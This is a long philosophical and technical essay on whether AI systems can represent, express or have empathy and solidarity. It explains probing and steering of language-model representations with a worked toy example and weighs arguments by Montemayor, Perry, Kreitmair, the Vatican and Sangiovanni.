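# Empathy and solidarity in machines: what statistical models can represent, and what follows for automated decisions

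## Empathy, sympathy, solidarity and how a model learns a concept

Empathy is the capacity to work out, share and respond to what another person feels. Solidarity is a bond between people who take up a common cause or one another's troubles. Philosophers and psychologists developed both concepts to describe human beings, but they now also come up in arguments about software. Language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, write messages that many readers find comforting. Other programs help decide who gets a benefit, a job or an insurance policy. People disagree about whether a system without feelings can exhibit empathy or solidarity, and about whether the numbers a model learns from data can represent these concepts.

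A tenant who has been out of work for a year and a half receives an eviction notice. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 on almost the same case. The model was given a message from a user who had been unemployed for 18 months, had no savings left and no longer knew what to do.

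Suppose that in one week the tenant deals with a chatbot, a benefits office and a tenants' union. The chatbot answers a late-night message by calling the situation frightening, saying that losing a job is no disgrace, and listing some steps to take in the morning. The benefits office uses software to turn the tenant's income, savings and household size into a score, which largely determines how soon anyone opens the file. The union, whose members pay dues and attend each other's hearings, sends two people to sit beside the tenant in court.

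The chatbot offered the warmest words, but it loses nothing if the eviction goes ahead. The office sent a reference number, but it may pay the rent with money from taxpayers who will never meet the tenant. People call that solidarity, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Solidarity in Social and Political Philosophy* (2023) lists "the welfare state is an expression of solidarity among citizens" among the ordinary uses of the word. The two union members came even though they may have felt little that morning beyond annoyance at the early start.

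### The parts of empathy

Psychologists usually divide empathy into three parts, which *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* (Rubin, Arnon and colleagues, 2024) describes. Cognitive empathy is working out what another person feels and why. Affective empathy is feeling something of what another person feels, while knowing that the feeling is the other person's. Empathic concern is caring about another person's welfare and being ready to act on it. *The development of cognitive and affective empathy from ages 3 to 20* (2026) uses the same components.

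A caseworker who reads the tenant's file and infers that the tenant must be close to panic is using cognitive empathy. If the tenant's sister feels her stomach tighten at the news, she is experiencing affective empathy. A neighbour who calls the landlord to ask for another month shows empathic concern, whatever the neighbour feels.

The proviso about knowing whose feeling it is excludes emotional contagion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* separates from affective empathy. In emotional contagion, people catch a mood from those around them and take it for their own, as a newborn may do when it cries at another baby's crying. The entry also distinguishes empathy from personal distress, in which people respond to someone else's trouble by focusing on their own discomfort. If the sister becomes so upset that she stops answering the phone, she has moved from empathy to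 distress.

Cognitive empathy is the least demanding of the three. Someone has it if they know from a textbook what depression is like and infer from a diagnosis that a patient feels sad. The same encyclopedia entry raises the possibility that the label is misleading for this reason, since most people associate empathy with knowing "from the inside" how things are for another person. This matters for machines because statistical models make inferences from evidence. Rubin and colleagues therefore expected AI to do well at recognising emotions, but held that it had neither of the other two capacities.

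In human beings, the parts of empathy seem to separate only partly. Concern does not seem to require shared feeling, since recognizing that somebody is in need may be enough. Shared feeling does not guarantee concern either, as compassion fatigue in nurses and social workers shows. *Therapeutic modulation of empathy* describes partly distinct brain networks for the affective and cognitive parts, and notes that either can fail while the other survives. *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* cites two meta-analyses that found significant deficits in both parts, only somewhat larger on the affective side. This weakens the common example of the psychopath as a person who reads others perfectly well and feels nothing for them. A machine with excellent cognitive empathy and no affective empathy would therefore have no close human counterpart, so analogies with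 cold but perceptive people deserve some caution.

### Sympathy in Hume and Smith

Until the twentieth century, writers in English called all of this sympathy. In *Of the love of fame*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume describes sympathy as a process that carries a feeling from one mind to another. An observer notices outward signs, such as a face or a tone of voice, and forms an idea of the feeling behind them. The idea then gains "force and vivacity" until it becomes the feeling itself. Hume could treat this as one continuous change because he believed that a passion and the idea of it differ only in strength.

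The extra strength comes from the observer's relation to the other person. Hume thought that each of us has a constant and lively sense of self, and that some of this liveliness passes to people who resemble us, live near us or belong to our family. As evidence, he cited people of good family who lose their money and leave to do humble work among strangers. Contempt hurts them less there because nobody who looks down on them is both a relative and close by.

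Smith argued in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) that sympathy depends mainly on imagination. We can never perceive through our senses what our brother suffers on the rack, he wrote, so we have to imagine ourselves in his place, and we then feel a weaker version of what we would feel there. Smith granted that grief and joy sometimes seem to spread directly from one person to another. But he thought such sympathy "extremely imperfect" until we learn the cause, which is why we ask a weeping stranger what has happened. Knowing the cause matters even more with anger. When we see a man in a rage and don't know what provoked him, we tend to side with the people he is shouting at.

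Smith concluded that sympathy arises more from the other person's situation than from seeing their emotion. A spectator can therefore feel something the other person does not feel at all. For example, we blush for a man who behaves badly without noticing, and we grieve for the dead.

These accounts set different requirements for a machine. A program that detects distress in the tenant's words has roughly what Hume calls an "idea", but it remains open whether anything in the program could turn that idea into a feeling. Smith's account requires more at the start, because the program would need to take in the tenant's whole situation and bring some standpoint of its own to it. *Artificial Sociality* (2025), an essay from AdamSmithWorks, applies Smith's standard to robots and leaves open whether they can ever imagine themselves in another's circumstances.

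The word "empathy" came later, as a translation of the German *Einfühlung*, "feeling into". Greiner, in *1909*, follows the usual account, which credits the psychologist Edward Titchener with the translation and dates it to that year. Lanzoni (2017) corrects this account in *Empathy's Translations*. The translation was in print by 1908, and the psychologist James Ward also proposed it. Many of the word's first uses concerned art and nature. German writers on aesthetics had used *Einfühlung* for the way a viewer feels the upward strain in a stone column, and Titchener defined empathy as an image of bodily movement that a person projects into an object. The word entered English partly as a name for what people read into things that feel nothing, so the chatbot is a less novel case than it first appears. Psychologists have since come to use "empathy" for relations between people, and "sympathy"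 now means something close to empathic concern.

### Two kinds of solidarity

Solidarity, by contrast, comes from a term in French law, where people who signed a contract *in solidum* each became liable for the debts of all. The creditor could demand the money from any signatory, even one who did not like the others or know how they felt.

Philosophers now distinguish two senses of solidarity. "Solidarity among" is a mutual relation in which members of a group share a cause and one another's fate. "Solidarity with" is one-sided support that an outsider gives to a person or group, as when a stranger sends money to earthquake victims. The tenants' union is an example of mutual solidarity, since the tenant is obliged to attend other members' hearings in turn. Some philosophers deny that one-sided support is solidarity at all.

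### How text becomes numbers

A language model operates on numbers, so a program first cuts the tenant's message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called a vector, for each one. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, uses 768 numbers per token, and larger models use thousands. The model then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which revises every token's vector by mixing in information from the tokens before it. After the final layer, the model uses the last token's vector to compute a probability for each token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

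The model learns these numbers during training, as an algorithm adjusts it a little at a time to improve its predictions of real text. Researchers call the resulting vector, or list of numbers, for a word, text or situation a learned representation.

The mixing between layers adds context to each word's vector. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) followed the phrase "You never fail" through GPT-2 small. In the first layers, the vector for "fail" lay on the negative side of a scale from bad to good. A few layers later, after the model had mixed in "never", it lay on the positive side.

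Talking about a side or a scale treats vectors as positions in a space. Subtracting one position from another gives a step with a length and a direction. The step from "man" to "woman" is roughly parallel to the step from "king" to "queen", which is why *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) can describe a concept as a direction between paired words. The idea that many concepts work this way is called the linear representation hypothesis.

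### Directions, probes and steering

A toy model shows how researchers find a direction and what they do with it. Suppose a model used only two numbers for each sentence, and gave these values to two sentences from people in distress and two from a letting agent's brochure:

| Sentence | Vector | Score along the direction |
|---|---|---|
| "They are evicting us on Friday." | (3, 6) | 6.6 |
| "I have nowhere to sleep tonight." | (5, 4) | 6.2 |
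| "The lease runs for twelve months." | (0, 2) | 1.6 |
| "The kitchen faces the street." | (2, 0) | 1.2 |

The average of the distressed sentences is (4, 5) and the average of the neutral ones is (1, 1). Subtracting the second from the first gives (3, 4). That vector has length 5, because 3² + 4² = 5², and dividing by 5 gives a direction of length one, *d* = (0.6, 0.8). Researchers use the same method, called difference-of-means, on real models, with more numbers per vector and more examples.

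A probe is a simple test that detects a concept in the model's internal activity. Here it multiplies the first number by 0.6 and the second by 0.8, and adds the results. The distressed sentences score above 6 and the neutral ones below 2, so a cut-off of 3.9, halfway between the two averages, separates them. If the model represents the tenant's message as (4, 4), the message scores 5.6, and the probe classes it as distressed.

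Steering runs the other way. A researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the model's activity while it is producing text, and looks at whether the output changes:

*h*′ = *h* + *αd*

where *h* is the original vector and *α* sets the strength. Take the sentence about the kitchen, (2, 0), and add *d* with a strength of 5. The result is (5, 4), which is exactly the vector for "I have nowhere to sleep tonight". From that point on, the toy model would continue the brochure as if somebody had just said they were homeless.

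A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model, but the model might not use it. Steering tests whether it does. Tigges and colleagues prompted GPT-2 with a glowing film review and added larger and larger negative multiples of their sentiment direction. The completions became steadily harsher but still made sense as English. They had found one version of that direction using only 30 positive and 30 negative English adjectives.

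To study emotions, Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activity over the stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions to get a vector for that emotion. To test the vectors on the tenant's message, they measured the model's activity at the colon after the word "Assistant", the last token before the model's reply begins.

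Directions in real models are less tidy than in the toy example. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied 3,536 short texts in matched pairs, each pair describing the same event with a good and a bad outcome. For example, a restaurant might change a booking and explain it clearly, or explain it badly and leave people waiting. Averaged over many pairs, the step from bad to good pointed in almost the same direction in new texts as in the ones used to find it, with a cosine of 0.95 to 0.98, where 1 means exactly the same direction. Yet for an individual pair, this shared direction typically captured only 17 to 30 per cent of the squared distance between the two versions. Some of the rest varied systematically with tone and audience, such as whether the text was formal or meant for a child. If a single direction misses this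 much of the difference between good and bad, a single direction for empathy would probably capture the concept only roughly at best.

The choice of method can also matter. A trained probe learns its own weights, whereas the toy example reused the difference of means. Tigges and colleagues found that the two methods gave practically the same sentiment direction in GPT-2's first layer. But *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) shows a case in which positive and negative examples overlap heavily along the difference-of-means line, although a trained classifier separates them fairly well. Steering also works much better for some concepts than for others. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found that it tends to succeed where the two sets of examples lie well apart, as they do in the table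 above.

Even a direction that perfectly represented distress would not show that a model cares about the person in distress. The model's makers could use it to detect that a text is about someone in trouble, and steering might show that it affects the reply. But a landlord's software could compute the same score to find tenants desperate enough to accept a bad settlement.

### What "exhibit" can mean

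The question of whether a system exhibits empathy or solidarity can combine up to four separate questions. One is whether the system represents the concept, meaning that something in its internal activity correlates with distress, concern or a shared cause. Probes and steering can provide evidence about this. The chatbot may well meet this test. The benefits software in the tenant's case does not, because its formula uses only income, savings and household size and so cannot represent fear.

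Another question is whether the system expresses empathy, meaning that it produces words readers judge empathic. Researchers can test this by asking readers. Such expression requires no internal activity, since readers can judge even the words on a printed condolence card empathic.

Steering cannot show whether the system feels anything or cares about anyone. Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for internal patterns that shape a model's behaviour as an emotion would shape a person's, and they state that such patterns do not imply any subjective experience. Whether a system feels and whether it cares may also be separate questions, since people can be concerned for someone without sharing that person's feelings.

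The last question is whether the system is committed to anyone. Commitment shows over time and through sacrifice, as when the union members get up early for someone else's hearing. It can exist outside the software. If the law entitles the tenant to housing support, the office has to pay, even though its scoring program represents nothing of the tenant's fear and nobody in the building has read the message that the chatbot answered kindly.

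## The argument that empathy requires feeling

The claim that a machine without feelings cannot be empathic is nearly as old as the chatbot. Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT, who wrote the conversation program ELIZA in the 1960s, thought that nobody could help another person with an emotional problem without sharing that experience, according to a passage quoted by the AI Now Institute. Most people who defend the claim today accept that a machine can work out what someone feels, but they disagree about what is still missing. Some say it is feeling itself, and others say it is a motive to help, a personal sacrifice, a free choice to take someone seriously, or a body.

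### From "no feelings" to "no emotions"

Vaidya (2024), in *Can machines have emotions?*, sets out the most common argument and calls it naïve:

1. Anything that has emotions must be able to feel.
2. Machines cannot feel.
3. So machines cannot have emotions.

To reach a conclusion about empathy, the argument must also assume that empathy involves having an emotion. Some definitions require this explicitly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a definition from de Vignemont and Singer that counts only affective empathy as empathy. In The Conversation's *Empathetic AI has more to do with psychopathy than emotional intelligence*, the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn makes congruence of feelings the first of three criteria for empathy.

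Vaidya disputes the first premise. Emotions have a felt side, a bodily side and a cognitive side, which is the attitude or judgement involved. William James argued in 1884 that an emotion is the feeling of changes in one's own body, and on that view the naïve argument looks sound. Vaidya holds instead that a judgement makes some emotions what they are. The main example is anger, and the main evidence is that people can regulate their emotions. A lawyer who has learned to keep a steady pulse and a level voice in court may still be angry with a landlord, because she judges that he has wronged her client and she means to do something about it.

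Vaidya does not extend this to every emotion. Rage, unlike anger, essentially involves a feeling, so a machine could not have it. The argument concerns what is possible for an inorganic machine with artificial general intelligence and does not imply that any chatbot now in use gets angry.

This helps the case for machine empathy more with some emotions than with others. If the tenant from the previous section is angry with the landlord, a machine that could make the right judgement might share that anger. If the tenant is frightened, it is harder to say what the machine would share. Fear includes a judgement that something bad is coming, but a person who wants company in their fear probably wants more than agreement with that judgement. Vaidya's reply therefore refutes the general inference from "no feelings" to "no emotions", but the inference remains fairly strong for dread and grief, which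 are common reasons for wanting empathy.

### A motive to help

Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, confine themselves to medicine and conclude that empathic AI is "impossible, immoral, or both". Their case for "impossible" runs roughly as follows:

1. Patients benefit when a clinician follows their feelings in real time and attends to them as particular people.
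2. Attention of this kind needs an agent with a motive to help.
3. AI systems have no such agency or motive.
4. So AI systems cannot give patients this kind of empathy, however much engineers improve them.

They support the first premise with studies of consultations. Patients often begin with a hint, such as saying anxiously that a headache keeps coming back, and disclose more only when they sense that the doctor has noticed it. Patients fail to follow about half of all medical recommendations. Trust in the doctor is the best predictor of whether they follow the advice, and that trust depends heavily on whether the doctor seems genuinely worried by worrying news. Cancer patients who sensed empathy when they heard their diagnosis later sought treatment and support groups more actively.

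These findings all concern what patients perceived. Montemayor and colleagues accept this, and write that the better outcomes require the patient to feel empathised with. The studies therefore show that perceived empathy helps. Real empathy would be necessary for these outcomes only if nothing else could produce the same perception, and experiments would have to test that.

The argument also relies less on feeling than its conclusion suggests. The person who gives empathy needs no particular qualia, the philosophers' term for the felt qualities of experience, and can even do worse by attending to their own state of mind. Montemayor and colleagues add that their objection would still apply to a conscious artificial system, because it would lack the social and emotional motivation behind human attention. This is hard to reconcile with their earlier claims that empathy is grounded in biological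 experience and that simulations are deficient because they have no "affective resonance". They try to resolve the tension by treating resonance as closely following the patient's emotional shifts. If that is what resonance means, the argument depends mainly on empathic concern and only a little on affective empathy.

Their first argument for the third premise is dated. They describe AI as representing a hypothetical patient and applying that representation to a real one by an algorithm or rule of inference. But a language model's reply to the tenant draws on every detail of the message, including the 18 months without work, so it need not be a reply to tenants in general. Their second argument, that a machine can help only by accident because no intention to help guides it, has held up better.

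"Accident" seems too strong. A calculator has no wish to get sums right, but it does so because engineers designed it to. Developers likewise train chatbots to give replies that people find helpful. Montemayor and colleagues could answer that the intention then belongs to the developers, who have never met the patient and may care more about keeping a customer. That answer is reasonable, but it is an objection to the developers' motives rather than to the machine's lack of feeling.

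Montemayor and colleagues also draw on Wittgenstein, who pointed out that people do not discover their own sadness by noticing that their head is hanging. On this account, people do not understand others by matching outward signs to their own inner states either. Montemayor and colleagues take this matching to be the only method open to a machine. Yet a language model does not appear to use it, since it learns how people express sadness from text and does not need to consult any sadness of its own. There is a real difference between people and machines here, but it does not show that the machine's way of understanding must fail. *The compassion illusion* makes the case more bluntly, saying that genuine empathy lies in the willingness to take part in someone's emotional world and calling what a chatbot does "affective inference".

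The definition of empathy used in health care also counts against this argument. Howcroft, Benford and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, trace a split that began in the 1950s and 1960s. In everyday English, empathy still meant sharing a feeling, while health care came to define it as understanding a patient's emotional experience, without sharing it, and communicating that understanding. Requiring a chatbot to feel the patient's fear would therefore hold it to a stricter standard than clinicians usually face.

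The reply works well against the naïve argument but less well against Montemayor and colleagues, because the medical standard still includes something like concern. An analysis of definitions cited by Howcroft and colleagues lists listening, understanding, checking that understanding with the patient, some emotional response such as concern, and caring behaviour. But *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) argues that different uses of AI require different sets of empathic capacities, so a program that only has to notice that a patient sounds distressed may need very few of them.

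### Words that cost nothing

Perry (2023), in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, starts from the observation that people welcome an empathic message until they learn that an AI wrote it. Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, quote two explanations from Perry's article. The first is that once people know the source, they no longer sense that anyone shares their pain or joy. The second is that human empathy is demanding and limited, so a person who gives it to you shows that you matter, while an AI devotes neither time nor emotion to you, so its words cannot show this.

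Rubin, Perry and their colleagues develop the point about effort by noting that people often avoid empathising when they can, and favour those close to them. Someone who empathises has therefore made an effort they could have avoided or made for someone else. A chatbot would respond with much the same enthusiasm to anyone.

*Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) turns this into a claim about information: genuine empathy changes what the recipient expects of the relationship, including how far the other person will stand by them later. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how the signal can fail. Suppose that half of the tenant's acquaintances would help in a crisis and half would not. Writing a long, thoughtful message takes an evening, so 80 per cent of the helpers write one and only 20 per cent of the others do. By Bayes' rule, the chance that someone who wrote would also help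 is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80.

Now suppose that everyone gets a program that writes the message in seconds, and that 95 per cent of the helpers and 90 per cent of the others send one. The chance becomes

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.51.

The messages may be just as kind as before, but the tenant learns almost nothing from receiving one.

In this calculation, whether a friend is a helper depends on whether they reliably turn up, not on how much they feel. The argument from sharing requires affective empathy, whereas the argument from cost requires only concern or a lasting commitment. The argument from cost also applies to people who send a chatbot's words as their own. *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (Perry, 2026) extends it to replies that a person wrote and an AI edited.

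Tagesson and Stenseke reject both explanations. They answer the argument from sharing by saying that the value of empathy does not depend on the recipient's attitude. A parent's empathy is good for a child whether or not the child believes in it, and attitudes to AI may change. But the parent in this example does empathise, so the example shows that real empathy can be valuable without the recipient's belief in it. It leaves open whether belief is enough when there is no real empathy.

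Critics of the argument from cost cite an experiment in which people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more empathic and more willing to hug a member of another group. The people they hugged probably wouldn't have found the hug less genuine had they known about this belief. But even with the belief, giving the hug took a moment and some nerve, and the person could have walked past.

Tagesson and Stenseke also imagine a personalised algorithm that treats one user as more important than anyone else and grows closer to that user over time. This would answer the complaint that a chatbot responds to everyone alike, but favouring one user would still involve no sacrifice, since a company could run a million copies, each prioritising a different customer. Their objection to the word "never" in Perry's title is stronger, because the way present chatbots behave does not determine what later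 systems could convey.

People do not always want a signal of this kind. Rubin and colleagues place patients on separate scales for how much they want practical tools and how much they want human connection. A tenant who mainly needs to know which form to file in the morning loses little if the advice took no effort to write. Callers to crisis helplines stand to lose more, since research that Rubin and colleagues cite found that they call mainly to have someone to talk to.

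### Recognition

In *The Fundamental Fallacy of “Empathic AI”*, in the bioethics journal *Hastings Center Report*, Kreitmair (2025) argues that patients are owed recognition, which is more basic than empathy. The term comes from Hegel, and Kreitmair uses it to mean that one person regards another as a subject whose reasons count.

The paper illustrates this with an invented patient, Mrs Miller, who is 63 and has had chest pains and two fainting spells. She wants to put off a heart test because her son has just had a baby and she has a flight booked for the next day. Her cardiologist takes the family's needs seriously as a reason to wait, then advises against it. Kreitmair compares this with Linda, an "AI nurse" from the company Hippocratic AI, whose products cost less than nine dollars an hour. In a demonstration call to an actor playing a heart patient, Linda asks about his grandchildren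 and the breed of his dog before turning to his medication. On-screen captions describe Linda as building rapport and expressing empathy.

Kreitmair's argument can be put in four steps:

1. In most clinical encounters patients can justifiably expect mutual recognition, and an encounter without it is not a good one.
2. Recognition has to be voluntary, conscious and mutual.
3. Chatbots do not choose what they say, are not conscious, and cannot be parties to a mutual relation.
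4. So most encounters between patients and chatbots are not good, even if they have good results.

The voluntariness condition excludes forced words. If I dangle someone off a skyscraper until she says she recognises me as an equal, she has not recognised me. The mutuality condition comes from Hegel's story of a lord and a bondsman. The lord wants the bondsman's recognition but treats him as an object, so nothing the bondsman says can provide it. Kreitmair thinks a patient who seeks recognition from a chatbot is in the lord's position. It also follows that a patient who shouts insults at Linda wrongs nobody.

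For Kreitmair, recognition requires cognitive empathy but not shared feeling. A professor who gives a heartbroken student an extension can recognise the student without feeling heartbroken too. Kreitmair argues that cognitive empathy requires consciousness, because taking another person's perspective means imagining their situation, and all imagining begins as conscious imagining.

By cognitive empathy, Kreitmair means imagining oneself in the other person's place, which is closer to what Adam Smith called sympathy. Montemayor and colleagues and Rubin and colleagues mean inference from evidence, so they do not necessarily contradict Kreitmair when they expect AI to do well at cognitive empathy. A critic who shares their definition can reject Kreitmair's argument that cognitive empathy requires consciousness.

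The claim that present chatbots are not conscious is supported only by a footnote that calls the opposite view implausible. Many readers will agree with the claim, but an argument meant to show what chatbots cannot do would be stronger with more support for it.

Mutuality raises more problems. Kreitmair allows that a patient who lacks capacity may be unable to recognise anyone, and infers that recognition may not be essential to a good encounter with such a patient. Kreitmair therefore takes no position on companion robots for people with dementia, such as the robotic seal Paro. Yet a nurse who treats a man with advanced dementia as a person, and explains to him what she is about to do, seems to give him something important although he cannot return it. If recognition can have value in one direction, the case against Linda should rest on Linda's failure to recognise the patient more than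 on the patient's inability to recognise Linda. In *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT*, Currie considers empathy from person to machine, and argues that, on the standard accounts, people cannot empathise with ChatGPT because it has no interests, values or beliefs of its own for them to adopt.

Kreitmair answers two objections. The first is that some patients prefer chatbots, partly because they feel less judged. Kreitmair replies that acceptance means something only when it comes from someone who could have disapproved, and that patients' preferences can settle whether to use a chatbot for transactions such as booking an appointment, but not for most clinical encounters. The second objection is that there are too few clinicians. Kreitmair replies that staff shortages do not oblige health systems to offer inadequate care. This reply is more convincing for a hospital manager than for a patient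 who has nobody to talk to, because an encounter that falls short of good can still be better than none, and Kreitmair's argument does not rule that out. Kreitmair does accept chatbots as a source of facts that supplements clinicians, provided that developers remove the names, faces and small talk.

### Having a body

The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025) sets the most demanding standard. It holds that emotions reflect how a whole person relates to the world and to their own life, with the body playing a central part, and are more than facial expressions or phrases produced in response to a prompt. It describes true empathy as listening, welcoming another person as irreducibly different from oneself, and understanding what their silences mean. On this account, an AI can simulate empathic responses but cannot experience empathy, because it has no life of its own to relate to. The argument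 draws on all three parts of empathy and adds a lasting relationship between two people.

The Vatican's reasons are partly theological, and a reader who does not share its view of the person may not accept the premise about emotions. James's theory supports a similar conclusion on secular grounds, since a system with no body has no bodily changes to feel.

"Embodied" can mean either that the one who empathises must have a body, though, or that the body must be present. Callers to a telephone helpline never see the volunteer's body, and few people would call the volunteer's empathy fake for that reason.

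Research on touch is relevant to the question of presence. *Why care resists coding* (Wagner, 2026) cites reviews in which gentle human touch lowered stress hormones and blood pressure, and people rated it as more comforting than robotic touch even when the physical stimulus was identical. In one experiment, a small humanoid robot touched people's shoulders during a stressful video. Their heart rates were lower than a comparison group's, but their stress hormones and reported distress did not differ significantly, and up to 36 per cent disliked the touch or would have preferred not to have it. Wagner does not conclude that only human touch can help. The same touch can reassure or intrude depending on consent and who gives it, so the studies show the importance of the relationship at least as much as the importance of human skin.

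If a body were the only thing missing, engineers could try to supply one. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) compares this to building a castle in a theme park. Towers and parapets make the castle recognisable, but it would seem more authentic if skilled craftsmen had built it with 18th-century methods. A robot's empathy might likewise seem more authentic if it came about through something like the process that produces empathy in people. The analogy implies that authenticity comes in degrees and depends on how something came about, which is a softer position than the Vatican's. It also raises the separate question of whether anyone should build such a robot.

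Wagner's main objection to replacing carers is about responsibility. Care, in this account, includes being answerable for how one interpreted and met a patient's needs. Wagner describes a discharged patient who gets automated messages asking about pain and fever. The system may catch warning signs and sound attentive, but no professional is there to notice what the patient has left out, or to answer for missing it. A warm tone can make the professional's absence harder to see. The objection would apply even to a machine that had feelings, if nobody had to answer for what it did.

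### Help from an empty source, and whether it deceives

*In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) asks whether AI's expressions of empathy do people good, and leaves aside whether AI can be empathic. Its four authors, who had previously disagreed about the value of empathy, agree that a person who feels heard and cared for is usually better off. They also agree that people can get some of this benefit from what they know to be a simulation, much as they can become attached to a television character.

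They also see advantages over human empathy. When they tried prompts based on classic experiments, ChatGPT did not avoid strangers, did not tire, and expressed empathy equally for different groups. It also did not break rules of fairness to favour a person it had expressed sympathy for. These trials were informal, so they suggest a possible advantage rather than establish one.

The reply refutes the claim that empty words can do no good. It does not address the arguments about the effort empathy takes, and Inzlicht and colleagues concede that people may feel most cared for when somebody has chosen to make an effort for them. They also list dangers of the same tirelessness. Users may lose patience with human friends, people may leave comforting others to a program, and a system that validates everything may encourage someone to exploit a partner.

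Other researchers go further and change the definition of empathy. *What LLMpathy can tell us about received empathy* shifts attention from the giver to what the other person receives, and *Rethinking empathy in the age of AI* proposes defining empathy by the functions it serves in relationships. These approaches make it easier to study why a chatbot's message comforts people, but a new definition that counts the chatbot as empathic sets aside the question Montemayor, Perry and Kreitmair were asking.

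Montemayor and colleagues think simulated empathy is worse than nothing. They call it "the opposite of empathy" because it triggers responses in the patient that only a living agent should trigger. Whether it deceives patients depends on what they come to believe, and they might wrongly believe that a human is speaking. Inzlicht and colleagues regard hiding the source as dishonest and manipulative, and the Vatican calls it a grave ethical violation to misrepresent AI as a person for fraudulent purposes. Telling patients that they are talking to a machine solves this problem for most adults, though perhaps not for someone with dementia who forgets or never understood.

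A patient can also know that the speaker is a program and still believe that it feels something. Linda opened the demonstration call by saying "I'm your AI chronic care manager", so the program did not pretend to be human. A little later it said it was relieved that the patient was back home. If Linda feels nothing, that statement is false, even though the program had already disclosed that it was an AI. The chatbot that told the tenant the situation sounded frightening was describing the tenant's position, not claiming a feeling of its own, and such a description can be accurate whoever or whatever produces it. Developers could remove much of the deception by having chatbots talk about the user's situation and avoid reporting feelings that the developers have no reason to think the system has.

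Montemayor and colleagues accept a tool of roughly this kind, a "smart journal" that gives people feedback on their emotions. But they object to calling it empathy, even when users know what it is, because health systems under financial pressure could use the label to lower what patients expect from staff. This worry does not depend on anyone having a false belief about the machine.

### The tired professional

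Clinicians do not always feel what their words suggest either. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* found that 29 of 101 articles raised concerns about empathy or humanness, and cites one team's observation that not all professionals excel in this respect. The University of Leicester's *AI is beating doctors at empathy* says that burned-out doctors struggle to maintain empathy, and that at least a third of general practitioners worldwide report burnout, with rates above 60 per cent in some specialties.

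Eleven hours into a shift, a nurse might tell a frightened patient, "This must be very hard," while feeling only the wish to sit down. The arguments lead to different conclusions about whether she is showing empathy.

| Argument | What it mainly requires | Does the tired nurse meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The naïve argument, with a strict definition of empathy | Affective empathy | No |
| Perry, on sharing | Affective empathy | No |
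| Perry, on cost | Effort that shows concern | Yes, if the words took effort |
| Montemayor and colleagues | Attention guided by empathic concern | Only if she is still attending |
| Kreitmair | Freely taking the patient's reasons seriously | Yes, if those reasons still count for her |
| Vatican | All three parts of empathy, in a person with a body | Not at that moment |
| Wagner | Someone answerable for the patient's care | Yes |

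A defender of the feeling requirement could reply that the nurse still has the capacity for empathy. She has felt for patients before and will again after some sleep, while the machine never has. This difference is real, but it changes the requirement from feeling to being able to feel. The patient then does not need the nurse to feel anything tonight, and the defender has to explain why an unused capacity should matter to someone who receives only the words.

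The answer about effort is perhaps the most convincing. Listening takes more effort when the clinician is tired, so if she pulls up a chair and asks what the patient is most afraid of, the patient learns more about how much she cares than from the same question at nine in the morning. If she recites the words on her way to the door, she makes almost no effort and the patient learns little, much as with a chatbot. She is answerable in both cases. If she misses a symptom because she did not listen, the patient can complain about her, and the hospital can be made to explain why she was working an eleventh hour.

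## Whether a machine can stand in solidarity with people

If the chatbot that comforted the tenant had ended its message with "I stand with you," it would have used a phrase that people often write to strangers and that commits them to very little. Most philosophers of solidarity expect more than words, but they pay less attention than writers on empathy do to what someone feels at a given moment. In *Solidarity*, Sangiovanni (2023) denies that solidarity is an emotion. People acting together may be frightened, bored or annoyed with one another, but their solidarity does not come and go with their moods. This might seem to strengthen the case that a machine can stand in solidarity with people.

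Suppose also that the tenants' union runs a software agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. It reads members' eviction notices, drafts their court papers and finds two people to attend each hearing. If several tenants have the same landlord, it suggests that they fight their cases together. The members vote on its instructions. But the chatbot belongs to a company that sells it to anyone, so it may be helping the landlord with a letter on the same night.

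### Sangiovanni's conditions

For Sangiovanni, solidarity is a kind of joint action. People act in solidarity when they identify with one another and, because of this,

1. each intends to do their part in overcoming some serious adversity by pursuing a nearer goal together;
2. each is committed to these aims, and to not bypassing the others' will, for example by coercing or deceiving them;
3. each is committed to sharing the others' fates in ways that matter to the struggle; and
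4. they trust one another to do all of this.

Identification can rest on a role, a condition, a way of life, a set of experiences or a cause. The chatbot has never rented a flat, so it does not share the tenant's condition. Sharing a cause is less restrictive, which explains how outsiders can become allies. But identification also involves understanding the others' situation, being moved by it, and treating the group's success as part of one's own flourishing. The union's agent may be able to understand the situation. Being moved requires feeling, so although Sangiovanni denies that solidarity is a feeling, feeling is still part of what normally grounds it on his account. The cause organises all of the agent's work, but it is unclear whether anything can go well or badly for the agent itself, as flourishing requires.

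Sangiovanni uses Jeff Bezos to show why identification matters. In 2020 Bezos posted a message supporting Black Lives Matter on Amazon's website and defended it to an angry customer. Sangiovanni imagines that he did so cynically, to help his business, but lost money instead. Bezos would then have done everything a sincere supporter would do, but he would not have acted in solidarity. If this is right, good conduct alone cannot show that a machine stands in solidarity with people either.

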